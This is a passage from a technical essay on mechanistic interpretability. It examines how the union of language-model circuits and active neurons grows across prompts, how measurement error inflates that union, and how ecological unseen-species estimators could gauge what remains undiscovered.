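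These figures imply that over 92% of the neurons have p between 1% and 10%. If tokens were independent, a neuron with p = 1% would have a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 460 tokens. Nearly the whole layer would then be in the union after about 500 tokens, and only the rarest 1% of neurons could take much longer. The distribution is too narrow for the union to follow a power law for long, although Li and colleagues describe it as long-tailed.

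### The union across a batch

In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the union in OPT-175B as they added inputs to a batch. Their sets are closer to circuits than a list of active neurons is. They ran the model once to find the neurons and attention heads with large outputs, then again with only those parts. Keeping about 5% of neurons and 20% of heads on a given token gave predictions similar to the full model's. This suggests that the sets are roughly sufficient, but it doesn't show that the model needs every part of them. For speed, the final system uses a small trained network to predict the sets.

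The number of neurons and heads in the union grew more slowly than the batch size. Liu and colleagues took this to suggest a power law instead of a uniform distribution, but a uniform distribution would also produce slower-than-linear growth. If each of 32 inputs used a random 5% of neurons, the union would contain 81% of them, far below the 160% that linear growth would imply. To support a power law, the measured curve would have to fall below this random-use baseline and keep the same exponent over a wide range of batch sizes.

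They also suggest putting similar inputs in the same batch, which would use the effect of dataset breadth to keep the union small, but they leave this as a proposal.

*Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer et al., 2025) measured the union of active neurons in other OPT models and in versions of Llama 2 that others had modified to have more inactive neurons. In OPT-66B, fewer than 1% of neurons in the early layers are active on an average token. The union in these layers stays small even for large batches, but it is larger in deeper layers. In a modified Llama model that used ReLU, most of the initial sparsity quickly disappeared as the batch grew, and there was no clear pattern across layers.

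The unions in OPT's early layers were small because the samples were small. When Shrestha and colleagues simulated a batch of 10,000, these layers approached full use. Rarely active neurons can easily produce this result. If every neuron were active on 0.5% of tokens, a batch of 64 independent tokens would activate only 27% of them, but a batch of 10,000 would activate practically all.

This differs sharply from Wild and Anderson's model, whose first layer used only 13% of its neurons over 8,192 tokens. The samples are similar in size, so the difference probably comes from the models and how they were trained. Wild and Anderson found that changing only the learning rate moved the first-layer share between 13% and 37%. Neither study therefore shows that early layers in general have a low or high limit on the share of neurons they use.

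Shrestha and colleagues describe the sparsity of attention heads as unaffected by batch size because the computer processes attention separately for each text, so it can skip different heads for different texts and never has to load their union. This isn't evidence that the union stays the same size as texts are added. Their counts over 100,000 tokens show that some heads are active much more often than others.

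### Active neurons and needed neurons

The language-model curves count neurons that are active, or that have large outputs, as the model processes a text, rather than the neurons it needs for a specified behavior. A neuron that tracks whether a quotation is still open may be active throughout an addition problem and have no effect on the answer. The difference between the two counts is probably large. OPT-6.7B activates about 3% of its neurons on a single token, while the circuit that Arora and colleagues found for the Dallas question contained 0.06% of Llama's neurons over the whole prompt. This comparison is rough because the models and criteria differ.

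In a ReLU model, setting an inactive neuron's activity to zero changes nothing, because it is already zero. The neurons that matter under zero ablation on at least one prompt must therefore be among those active on at least one prompt, so the union of active neurons sets an upper limit on their number. This limit doesn't apply to patching in activity from another prompt, which can switch an inactive neuron on.

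This limit is of little use for many newer models, because their smoother activation functions rarely output exactly zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that about 1% of neuron activities were zero in Falcon 7B, and about 0% in Llama 7B. By this criterion, almost the whole model would be in the union after one token.

An experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues comes closer to measuring which neurons a model needs as a text continues. After the model had processed 128 tokens, they alternated between letting it run normally and restricting it to neurons whose weights it had already loaded. When they switched every 16 tokens, this restriction made the model's predictions only slightly worse, while restricting it to randomly selected neurons made them notably worse. So the neurons added to the union late contributed little on average to predicting the next stretch of text. The number of needed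 neurons may therefore level off earlier than the number of active ones, though an average could hide a few tokens for which a new neuron was essential.

### The missing curve for circuits

Li and Subramani's 1,000 prompt circuits per task would be enough to plot how the union grows as prompts are added. Their reuse figures give only a lower bound on its size.

To cluster their circuits, Franco and colleagues arranged them in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each component that appears in at least one circuit. In the most detailed version, which separates edges by the direction they use, the table for GPT-2 Small could have up to 658,944 columns. The number it actually has is the union size for the whole dataset. One could get the growth curve by putting the rows in random order, counting the columns with an entry in the first n rows, and averaging the counts over many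 such orders.

Such a curve would be less informative if the individual circuits were large. If every circuit contains 10% of the model's neurons, random circuits would cover 65% of the model after 10 prompts and over 99% after 44. A real curve might then flatten because few neurons are left to add. With circuits of 257 neurons out of 459,000, as in the Dallas example, 1,000 random circuits would cover only 43% of the model, so the curve would have much more room to grow.

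Some of the growth would come from false positives, so the components would also need a causal test. One test would be to ablate everything outside the union of the first n circuits and measure faithfulness on new prompts. If faithfulness stopped improving while the union kept growing, the later additions would probably be unnecessary for most prompts.

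## How much of the growth comes from the measurement?

Most of the growth may come from the measurement. Components that enter a prompt's circuit by mistake stay in the union, so errors accumulate along with real components. Nobody seems to have measured the share of errors in a union of single-prompt circuits. The closest evidence comes from circuits for a copying task, whose overlaps imply that adding a second circuit built from similar data enlarges the union 85% to 97% as much as adding one built from a different kind of input.

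### Unions accumulate false positives

Suppose a model has N components that no prompt needs, and a tracing method wrongly includes each of them on a given prompt with probability e. After n prompts, errors alone add an expected

N · [1 − (1 − e)ⁿ]

components to the union. Take N = 300,000 neurons and e = 0.1%, and suppose the model also has 200 neurons that it really uses on every prompt:

| Prompts | False positives in the union | Real neurons in the union | Real share |
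|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 200 | 40% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 200 | 6% |
| 100 | 28,600 | 200 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 189,700 | 200 | 0.1% |

The true number of needed components stays at 200, but the measured number grows to nearly two thirds of the model. Keeping the false positives to 200 after 1,000 prompts would require an error rate of about one in 1.5 million.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent from prompt to prompt. If the method made the same 300 mistakes on every prompt, the total number of false positives would stay at 300. Real methods presumably fall between these two cases, because some neurons have noisier scores than others. For a given average error rate, unequal rates across neurons produce a smaller union, so the table is close to a worst case.

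Missed components have little effect on the union but a large effect on the consensus circuit. Suppose all 1,000 prompts in a dataset use a neuron, and the method misses it 1% of the time. The neuron enters the union almost immediately, but its chance of appearing in every prompt's circuit is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Some of the collapse in reuse that Li and Subramani found at their strictest thresholds may therefore be measurement error too.

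One remedy is to drop components that appear in very few circuits. In the example with 1,000 prompts, about 1,100 of the unneeded neurons turn up five or more times, and probably none turns up ten times. Dropping every neuron found in fewer than 1% of circuits would therefore remove practically all the false positives. But it would also remove any real neuron that fewer than 1% of prompts need, and a true growth curve would keep rising because of such neurons.

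### How the cutoff shapes the curve

A top-K% rule selects the same number of components for every prompt, even when few matter. With K = 10% and 300,000 neurons, a prompt that needs only 300 still gets a circuit of 30,000. The other 29,700 neurons have scores near zero, and small fluctuations determine which ones are included, so the union of circuits across prompts grows very quickly. If K is too small, the rule leaves out real components on the prompts that need the most.

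An absolute cutoff keeps every component whose score exceeds a fixed value, so the number of unneeded components it keeps depends on how far the cutoff is above the noise. If errors in the scores follow a normal distribution, a cutoff of 3.3 standard deviations keeps about 0.1% of unneeded components, as in the table. A cutoff of 5 standard deviations keeps fewer than one unneeded neuron per prompt on average, and about 170 over 1,000 prompts. Real errors probably include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so raising the cutoff would help less.

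Another problem with absolute cutoffs is that they produce larger circuits on prompts where the model strongly prefers one answer, because scores tend to be larger on those prompts. Setting the cutoff as a share of the metric, as Arora and colleagues did, largely avoids this.

With a faithfulness target, noise in the ranking can make the circuit larger. If a needed component is ranked 250th by mistake, the circuit also includes everything ranked above it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared EAP-IG with a slower search that tests edges directly. With the same number of edges, EAP-IG's circuits for a copying task had only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, compared with 79% to 99% for the slower search. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges as the slower search to reach 50%.

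Some searches find no circuit that meets the required threshold. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) traced IOI in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, and more than half produced no such circuit. The failure rate ranged from 0.3% to 78%, depending on the evaluation metric. If a researcher leaves out prompts whose searches fail, and those prompts tend to need unusual components, the growth curve will look too flat.

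### How much attribution scores vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much an edge's score varies between prompts. They computed exact scores in GPT-2 small by patching each edge individually, and compared these with scores from EAP, the simpler gradient method that EAP-IG refines. The standard deviation of an edge's score was often close to half the mean when computed exactly, and often larger than the mean under EAP.

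An exact score is the real effect of patching an edge on a given prompt, so a growth curve should reflect variation in exact scores. The additional variation under EAP inflates the union. Suppose the cutoff is 0.8 and an edge's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.2. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the cutoff is six standard deviations above the mean and the edge practically never passes. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the edge passes on about one prompt in 740, which gives it a 74% chance of being in the union after 1,000 prompts.

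Méloux and colleagues also resampled the prompts in each dataset 100 times, with replacement, and built a new averaged circuit from each sample. Across three models and three tasks, these circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 samples.

This instability may be worse than it would be for good circuits. In the tests of different settings on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the circuits had only 3 to 33 edges, so changing a few edges could greatly reduce the overlap. The IOI circuits among them also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and we shouldn't expect circuits that work this badly to be stable.

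### One prompt under many settings

Researchers might draw different graphs for the same prompt, and the union of those graphs can be much larger than the part they share. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned attribution graphs for short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with several combinations of node and edge thresholds. The union over these settings had about 40 times as many edges as the strict consensus, which contains only edges that survive every setting. In one breakdown, the consensus had 625 edges, or 2.5% of the union, and 73% of the union's edges survived fewer than half of the settings.

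The factor of 40 depends heavily on the choice of settings. The breakdown used three nested settings, so each looser graph contained all of the stricter ones. This made the consensus the strictest graph and the union the loosest, and the ratio only compares the sizes of those two graphs. Parekh noticed that nesting makes the consensus trivial and added settings that are strict about nodes but loose about edges, or the reverse. With nine such settings, two graphs of the same prompt had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. This is better evidence than the factor of 40 that pruning choices alone can change most of a graph.

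Some edges outside the consensus are real parts of the circuit, although Parekh labels those that survive fewer than half of the settings "noise". In a test on 20 prompts, copying the activity of the consensus nodes from another prompt moved the logits toward that prompt's answer by 19.4 on average. Copying the same number of random nodes moved them by 6.8, and copying every node in the union moved them by 34.2, so the rest of the union seems to contribute a good deal. Keeping only the strict consensus on each prompt would make a growth curve more stable, but it would also remove real components.

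The circuits in Mahale's experiment overlapped even less, with a median of 4%, largely because their sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. In about a third of the pairs, one circuit had at most 50 edges and the other had at least 5,000, so they couldn't overlap by more than 1%. Mahale also reduced each circuit to a short description of which layers it mostly uses and how spread out it is. These descriptions differed in 73% of all pairs, but in only 27% of pairs with equal edge counts. For pairs of random circuits with equal edge counts, they differed in 42%. So the discovered circuits contain information about the model, but reasonable choices of method can still lead to different conclusions.

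Nearly 80% of the variation in circuit size came from the interaction between the ablation method and the type of corrupted prompt. A researcher plotting a growth curve should therefore keep both the same for every prompt.

### Different circuits for the same copying task

A union can also grow because the model has several routes to the same answer and the method finds a different one each time. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues looked for this on a word-copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target.

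They took the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and added a control condition that sampled words according to how often they occur. For each condition, they built three circuits from separate sets of prompts. They did this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, goes through the edges and removes an edge if doing so changes the model's output by less than a threshold.

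Circuits from different bands had different edges, but so did circuits from the same band. If two circuits have a Jaccard overlap of J, their union is 2 / (1 + J) times their average size. Applying this to the published average overlaps shows roughly how much a second circuit enlarges the union:

| Model | Second circuit from the same band | Second circuit from another band |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 11% | 13% |
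| Pythia-160M | 26% | 28% |
| Pythia-410M | 38% | 40% |
| Pythia-1B | 35% | 37% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 44% | 46% |

Changing the band adds only one to three percentage points, although the difference in overlap is statistically detectable in every model. The same-band column includes some variation from new prompts, but ACDC also returned different edges when the researchers reran it on identical data. In a follow-up on subject–verb agreement, one rerun changed a Pythia-1.4B circuit from 405 edges to 429.

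The copying circuits also shared a nearly sufficient core of edges. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict, since those edges recovered 71% of circuit accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. About 1% of the edges found in just one condition appeared in all three extractions.

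### Do the differences matter?

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the structural differences had any function by starting with the edges common to all five conditions and adding the edges specific to one band. In Pythia-1.4B, adding these edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band that supplied them and by 73.3 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. Adding random edges raised accuracy by only one to three points. The structural differences therefore had a function, but it was mostly not specific to one band.

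These gains equal the published gaps between the common edges and the full circuits, so the test probably added everything else in each circuit, including edges that several bands share. If so, the test shows that whole circuits transfer well, but it is weaker evidence about the edges unique to one band.

A test that didn't use circuits also supports this conclusion. The researchers took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt from another band. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the output followed the inserted residual stream at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

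Some evidence suggests a real difference between bands. The added edges helped their own band by an extra 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to their ablation method, because the advantage vanished under zero ablation. But zero ablation left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so any advantage in them would have been hard to detect. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was about 5 to 7 points, though it varied too much to be statistically significant.

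Circuits built from the two more common bands also did worse on rarer words. In Pythia-1.4B they scored 72%, while circuits built from the rarer words scored about 83%. The researchers attribute the gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, so rare words may need a few more edges.

Most of these results concern average accuracy. In models above 70 million parameters, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts, but much of that agreement is expected by chance because both are usually right. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was near zero for circuits from the same band, so their mistakes coincided about as often as chance would predict. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015 and took it as evidence that different circuits for IOI aren't interchangeable. Since repeated extractions for one band also have a kappa near zero, a low kappa can't show that two circuits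 use different mechanisms.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

A union can also look sufficient too early if the test keeps more of the model than the union contains. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges, while the more common source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected edge. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions scored 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 in the smallest model. A test of a union of edges should therefore ablate all the unselected edges.

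### A task with two known mechanisms

These tests are informative only if they can detect separate mechanisms when a model has them. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by training ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy a token from the prompt or give an answer it had memorized in training.

Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating most of the attention heads ruined copying but not memorized answers, while ablating most of the MLP blocks ruined memorized answers but not copying. The researchers applied the same circuit tests to those six. Two circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.79 if they were for the same rule and 0.21 if they were for different rules. Adding a second circuit would therefore enlarge the union by about 12% if it were for the same rule and by 65% if it were for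 the other. Adding one rule's edges also did not help with the other rule (transfer was −6%).

This was a much easier case than a language model is likely to present. The models had only four layers, and the researchers excluded the one model whose memorized rule also depended on attention. Several limits also apply to the main experiment:

- It covers one model family and varies only word frequency, on a task that needs the same operation every time. The share of growth due to measurement could be much lower for arithmetic or trivia.
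- The researchers built each circuit from 64 to 256 prompts, so the results don't directly measure errors in single-prompt circuits.
- The edges connect whole heads and MLP blocks. Two bands could use the same edge for different features or at different token positions.
- The follow-up on subject–verb agreement repeated only the main tests of structure and transfer. There, gains on other bands were 94% to 99% of the gain on the original band.

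### Controls for a growth curve

A researcher could separate real growth from measurement error in four steps:

1. Trace every prompt several times and keep the components that appear in most of the runs.
2. Estimate how much the union would grow from noise alone.
3. Ablate the components that each new prompt adds, to confirm that they matter.
4. Check whether those components help only the kind of prompt that introduced them.

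Repeating a gradient method with identical inputs gives identical scores, so the runs should differ in something arbitrary, such as the choice of corrupted prompt. Suppose the errors are independent and each run has the 0.1% error rate from the first example. Keeping only neurons found in at least two of three runs on each prompt would reduce the false positives after 1,000 prompts from 190,000 to about 900. A real neuron that each run finds 90% of the time would still be kept 97% of the time. Errors that a method makes consistently would remain, so adding runs with a second method would help, since methods such as EAP-IG and RelP often disagree.

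One way to estimate the noise is to trace the same prompt 100 times and compare the union of those circuits with the union from 100 different prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes another baseline, which is to apply the interpretability method to randomized versions of the model that keep the architecture but not the computation under study. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish because the researchers ran many tests without correcting for chance. With a top-K% rule, comparing only circuit sizes against the randomized baseline works poorly, because the random model's circuits will be just as large.

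Subtracting the baseline is riskier than it looks. If the union has U components out of N candidates after n prompts, the estimated number of real ones is

T = N − (N − U) / (1 − e)ⁿ.

With N = 300,000, n = 100, U = 30,000 and e = 0.1%, T is about 1,600. If the true error rate is 0.095%, T is about 3,100, and if it is 0.105%, T is about 90. A small mistake in the error rate can change T by a factor of over 30, so it is much better to reduce the errors before estimating T.

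Ablation is a useful check because a component can pass a statistical screen without doing what the screen suggests. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports a group of heads that passed every earlier screen. Ablating them had a very different effect from ablating random heads, but the effect was opposite to what we would expect if the model needed them. For a growth curve, the researcher should remove the new components from the prompt's circuit while keeping everything outside the circuit ablated, because backup components could otherwise hide the effect. Testing only the new candidates, at 300 per prompt, takes about 300,000 runs for exact tests on 1,000 prompts, compared with 300 million for testing every neuron.

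The last step needs new prompts. Suppose tracing 36 + 59 adds ten neurons to the union. The researcher could add these neurons to the consensus circuit and measure faithfulness on other sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9, then on sums with different final digits. If the neurons help only with 6 and 9, they are good candidates for a special-purpose rule. If they help equally with all sums, they fill a general gap in the consensus circuit, and other neurons might fill it just as well. The researcher can test whether others do by checking if the union met the faithfulness target on 36 + 59 without the ten neurons.

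## Can a finite sample show that the union has stopped growing?

A finite sample of prompts can show that new prompts will add few components, but it can't show that none are left to find. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited number of traps. Their methods apply here if we treat each prompt as a trap and each component as a species. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have used these methods on circuits.

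Suppose a model has 1,000 components that each matter on one prompt in a billion. A researcher who traces 1,000 prompts will almost certainly see none of them. In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) make the general point that no amount of sampling can reveal the total number of species without some assumption about how rare a species can be.

One such assumption is a frequency floor, where a researcher ignores any component that appears in fewer than, say, 1% of prompt circuits. Even if 10,000 components each appeared in exactly 1% of circuits, 1,400 random prompts would have a better than 99% chance of revealing all of them. The researcher could then say that the union of components at or above the floor was complete. Without a floor, the researcher can only estimate what is missing.

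### New components on the next prompt

Let m be the number of prompts traced and S_obs the size of their union. Let Q1 be the number of components that appear in exactly one prompt circuit, and Q2 the number that appear in exactly two. Q1 and Q2 provide most of the information about how many components the sample missed. Chao and Colwell (2017) explain in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* that species found in many traps carry almost no information about undetected species, while rare species carry a lot.

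The simplest estimate comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. In the version for traps that can hold several species,

expected new components on the next prompt ≈ Q1 / m.

This follows from leaving out each of the m prompts in turn. The left-out prompt's circuit would add to the union of the others only the components found in no other circuit. Q1 is the total number of such components across all m prompts, and each belongs to a single prompt, so the average addition is Q1/m. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, describes the original estimator, for samples that each contain one species, in the same leave-one-out terms. Dividing Q1/m by the average circuit size gives the share of future appearances that will be new.

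In the first invented model from the discussion of growth curves, 20 components appear in every prompt circuit and 1,000 others each appear in 2% of circuits. After 100 prompts, the expected counts are S_obs = 887, Q1 = 271 and Q2 = 273, so the next prompt should add about 2.7 components. An average circuit has 40 components, so about 6.8% of the next circuit should be new, compared with a true figure of 6.6%.

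### Chao's estimate of the total

Anne Chao's estimator goes further and estimates how many components remain unseen:

1. Together, the unseen components should make Q1/m appearances on the next prompt. In the example this is 2.71.
2. The components seen once have an average probability of about 2·Q2 / ((m − 1)·Q1) of appearing on any given prompt. Here this is 2.04%.
3. Unseen components are presumably no more common, on average, than those seen once. There must then be at least 2.71 / 0.0204 = 133 of them.

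Adding these to the 887 already seen gives 1,020, the true total. The general formula is

S = S_obs + ((m − 1)/m) · Q1² / (2·Q2).

Chao originally derived this from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which for these quantities reads

Σ(1 − p)ᵐ · Σp²(1 − p)ᵐ⁻² ≥ [Σp(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹]²,

where p is the share of prompts whose circuits contain a given component. Apart from constants, the three sums are the expected numbers of components seen zero times, twice and once. The two sides are equal only if every component has the same p. In practice the condition is looser, since common components barely affect any of the three sums. Chao and Colwell conclude that the estimate is nearly unbiased if the rare species are about equally rare, however much the common ones vary. That holds in this example because all the rare components have p = 2%. If rare components differ in p, the formula gives only a lower bound.

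The estimate also has sampling error. Chao's formula for the 95% confidence interval gives 984 to 1,069 here, but it assumes that components appear independently. If the 1,000 rare components came in 50 bundles of 20, with one bundle per prompt, there would be only 50 independent units to count, and the standard error would rise from about 21 components to about 96.

### When the estimate falls short

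The next table applies the formula to the three invented models from before, using the expected counts after 100 prompts.

| Model | Union | Q1 | Q2 | Estimated total | Union after 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rare components at 2% | 887 | 271 | 273 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| 10,000 rare components at 0.2% | 1,834 | 1,640 | 163 | 10,020 | 10,020 |
| Power law | 354 | 177 | 44 | 706 | 3,544 |

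The estimator works well on the second model, even though 100 prompts reveal less than a fifth of its components. It can also help distinguish the first two models after ten prompts, when their unions are still almost the same size. By then, about 15 components should have appeared exactly twice in the first model and about 2 in the second. A Q2 of 2 is too small for a precise estimate, but it strongly suggests that many more components remain unseen.

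On the power-law model, the estimate of 706 is far too low. The union would pass it after about 400 prompts and keep growing. Most of the unseen components are far rarer than those seen once, so step 3 divides by too high a probability and undercounts them. More data doesn't fix this, because the estimate in this model is always about twice the current union. It would be about 2,240 after 1,000 prompts and 7,090 after 10,000. An estimate that keeps rising as prompts are added is therefore a sign of a long tail, and a researcher should report the estimate at several values of m.

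### How far ahead a forecast can reach

It is easier to forecast how many components the next batch of prompts will add than to estimate the total. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new butterfly species another two years of trapping in Malaya would yield. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Good and Toulmin later found a simple answer, which is to add and subtract the counts in turn:

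118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species.

For t times as many new prompts as old ones, the formula becomes

new components ≈ t·Q1 − t²·Q2 + t³·Q3 − …

With t = 1, the formula also works for the power-law model, where it correctly predicts that another 100 prompts will add about 147 components. For the first model it predicts 116, close to the true 115, as long as the 20 components that appear in every circuit are excluded. Those 20 provide no information about unseen components, but the formula would give each of them a weight of −1.

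The formula becomes unreliable beyond a doubling of the sample. At t = 2, a component found in all 100 circuits has a weight of −2¹⁰⁰, and even less common components get weights large enough to distort the estimate badly. Cutting the series off early doesn't fix this, because the last remaining term can dominate. Orlitsky and colleagues instead average over many cutoffs. The errors tend to alternate in sign as the cutoff moves, so they largely cancel.

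They proved that this gives useful forecasts for t up to a constant times log n, where n is the number of samples, and that no method can do fundamentally better for every possible distribution. Going from 100 prompts to 10,000 therefore only doubles the multiple of the sample that one can forecast.

A later paper, *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation*, found how quickly the best possible worst-case forecast improves with more data, as Eriksson (2026) summarizes in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the typical error takes 4 times as much data when forecasting for a sample twice the current size, 16 times as much for a sample four times the current size, and about 1,000 times as much for a sample ten times the current size.

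Orlitsky and colleagues' results cover samples that contain several species, but they assume that each species appears independently of the others. That assumption is doubtful for circuits because their components work together. Eriksson drops it for several of these forecasts and requires only that the number of species in a sample has an upper limit. Some limit is necessary because if all the animals on an island live in one cave, an explorer finds either none or all of them, and can't predict the discovery from earlier trips. Prompt circuits do have a maximum size, but a forecast may still be poor if one rare kind of prompt adds hundreds of components at once.

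Forecasting much further requires an assumption about the tail. For a power-law tail, Eriksson suggests estimating the exponent α as Q1 / S_obs and predicting that the union will grow in proportion to nᵅ. For the power-law model, this method predicts a union of about 3,560 components after 10,000 prompts, close to the true 3,544. For the first model, it predicts about 3,600, although that model's union can never exceed 1,020.

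One check is whether Q1 / S_obs stays constant as prompts are added. In the power-law model it stays near 0.5, while in the first model it falls from 0.82 after 10 prompts to 0.31 after 100. In the second model it falls only from 0.90 to 0.89 over the same range, and doesn't reach 0.31 until 1,000 prompts. A falling ratio can therefore rule out a power law, but a nearly constant ratio in a small sample is little evidence for one.

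### Counting components and covering behavior

A union can keep growing even when the additions hardly matter. After 10,000 prompts, the power-law union would still double over the next 30,000. But the next 40-component circuit would add only about 0.18 new components on average, so more than 99% of a typical circuit would already be in the union. For many purposes, this coverage is more useful than the union's total size, and it is much easier to estimate.

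Coverage of components doesn't determine how many new prompts will need an unseen component. In the first model, after 100 prompts, about 93% of new prompts would add at least one component to the union. If the same rare components appeared together in groups of 20, only 13% would. A researcher can distinguish these cases by counting the prompts whose circuits contain at least one component found in no other prompt's circuit.

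A new component may also have little effect on the answer. We can turn the leave-one-out argument into a direct test of this. For each prompt, we remove from the union the components found only in that prompt's circuit, ablate everything outside the reduced union, and measure faithfulness on that prompt. If faithfulness stays above the target, the other prompts had supplied enough components, even if the union was still growing.

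Testing a fixed union on new prompts supports a firmer conclusion. If the union meets the faithfulness target on every one of 300 new random prompts, then with 95% confidence it fails on fewer than 1% of prompts from the same source. This bound requires no assumption about how often rare components are needed, because it doesn't involve estimating how many are missing from the union. It wouldn't apply to a different template or a harder version of the task.

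### Union slices

Software engineers have long combined the parts of a program that different runs use. A program slice contains the statements that might affect a chosen variable at a chosen point. A static slice comes from analyzing the code without running it, so it covers every possible input but often includes far too much. A dynamic slice contains only the statements that affected the variable on one run, much like a prompt circuit.

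In *Union Slices for Program Maintenance*, Beszédes, Faragó and colleagues proposed taking the union of dynamic slices over many test inputs. This union slice approximates the realizable slice, the union over all possible inputs, which is very difficult or impossible to compute. The union slice is a lower bound on the realizable slice, and the static slice is an upper bound. If the two bounds coincide, the realizable slice is known and more inputs can't add to it, but in the team's experience this is likely only for programs of at most a few hundred lines.

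They tested the idea on a compression utility, a calculator and a text viewer, all C programs of about 4,500 to 21,500 lines. In most cases the union slices were far smaller than the static ones, and their growth slowed significantly after several representative runs. Szegedi, Gergely and colleagues (2007) repeated the comparison on Java programs in *Verifying the Concept of Union Slices on Java Programs*. Union slices that traced backward from a variable covered 5–20% of the program, compared with 25–45% for static slices. These union slices leveled off in size as the test runs stopped reaching new code.

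Circuits lack a useful upper bound of this kind because a transformer's parts are so densely connected that the equivalent of a static slice would be nearly the whole model. A researcher therefore has only the lower bound, and has to use statistics to estimate how many more components are needed.

De Lucia, Harman and colleagues note in *Unions of Slices are not Slices* that the union of two dynamic slices isn't necessarily a valid dynamic slice. The union of two circuits could also fail, since a component that one prompt needs might interfere with the answer on another. So the union needs its own faithfulness test on every prompt.

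### Species estimators in fuzz testing

Fuzz testing is the closest precedent for estimating what a union still lacks. A fuzzer runs a program on a huge number of generated inputs to find crashes, and the engineer has to decide when to stop. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposed treating each input as a sample and each behavior it triggers, such as a path through the code, as a species.

In one example, the fuzzer AFL ran for a week on the image library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, but no new ones in the last 18 minutes. Since 447 of the paths had come up only once, the Good–Turing estimate was one new path per 142,000 inputs, or about every 1.5 minutes. After 24 hours, AFL had found a new path just 31 seconds earlier, but the expected wait for the next had risen to 15 minutes. The time since the last discovery is evidently a poor guide to how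 soon the next will come, and the same is presumably true of a run of prompts that adds nothing to a union.

Estimates of the total were less reliable. Böhme used a version of Chao's formula for samples that each belong to one species. It gives about 6,370 paths in all from the 12-hour figures and about 5,200 from the 24-hour figures. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimate was 5,408. So the 12-hour estimate was probably too high, and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low. Chao's formula is a lower bound only on average, so the estimate from one sample can exceed the true total.

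Part of the problem is that AFL keeps inputs that reached something new and generates variations on them, so the probabilities change during the run, but the estimators assume they stay constant. When Böhme forecast the share of program statements that AFL would reach, eight of eleven forecasts were within one percentage point. But ten minutes into the run, the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7% and the actual figure was 83.3%. Tracing prompts one template at a time could cause similar errors. Even with random sampling, the estimates apply only to the dataset, just as Böhme's apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

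### What it would take to use these methods on circuits

The closest applications so far are to language models' inputs and outputs. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies a smoothed Good–Turing estimator to a model's outputs to estimate how much knowledge, such as theorems, the model has but hasn't yet expressed. Its experiments extrapolate from a sample of about 100,000 to one 100 times as large. That factor of 100 is almost nine times the natural logarithm of the sample size, so Orlitsky and colleagues' worst-case guarantee offers little reassurance at that range. *UCS* (2026) uses a similar estimator to choose which examples to put in a prompt.

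The data for circuits already exist. In the table of prompt circuits that Franco and colleagues built, Q1 and Q2 are the numbers of columns with exactly one and exactly two entries. Counting these would reveal little about the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, but it would be more informative for the model's 10,296 possible edges. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits could also be used, though many of the neurons seen only once would probably be marginal.

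Measurement error is a bigger obstacle here than in software. Böhme's framework requires that the same input always trigger the same behavior, but false positives in circuits differ from prompt to prompt and inflate Q1. With the earlier example's 300,000 unneeded neurons and 0.1% error rate, Chao's formula would estimate a total of about 300,000 after 100 prompts, even though the true total is only 200.

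With clean circuits, the same counts would also help a researcher decide how many more prompts to trace. For the model with 1,000 rare components, Chao and Colwell's formulas imply that 127 more prompts would bring the union from 87% to 99% of the estimated total. The researcher would need about 390 more prompts, including those 127, before expecting no component to appear in only one prompt's circuit.

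## Would an algorithm and a set of heuristics leave different growth curves?

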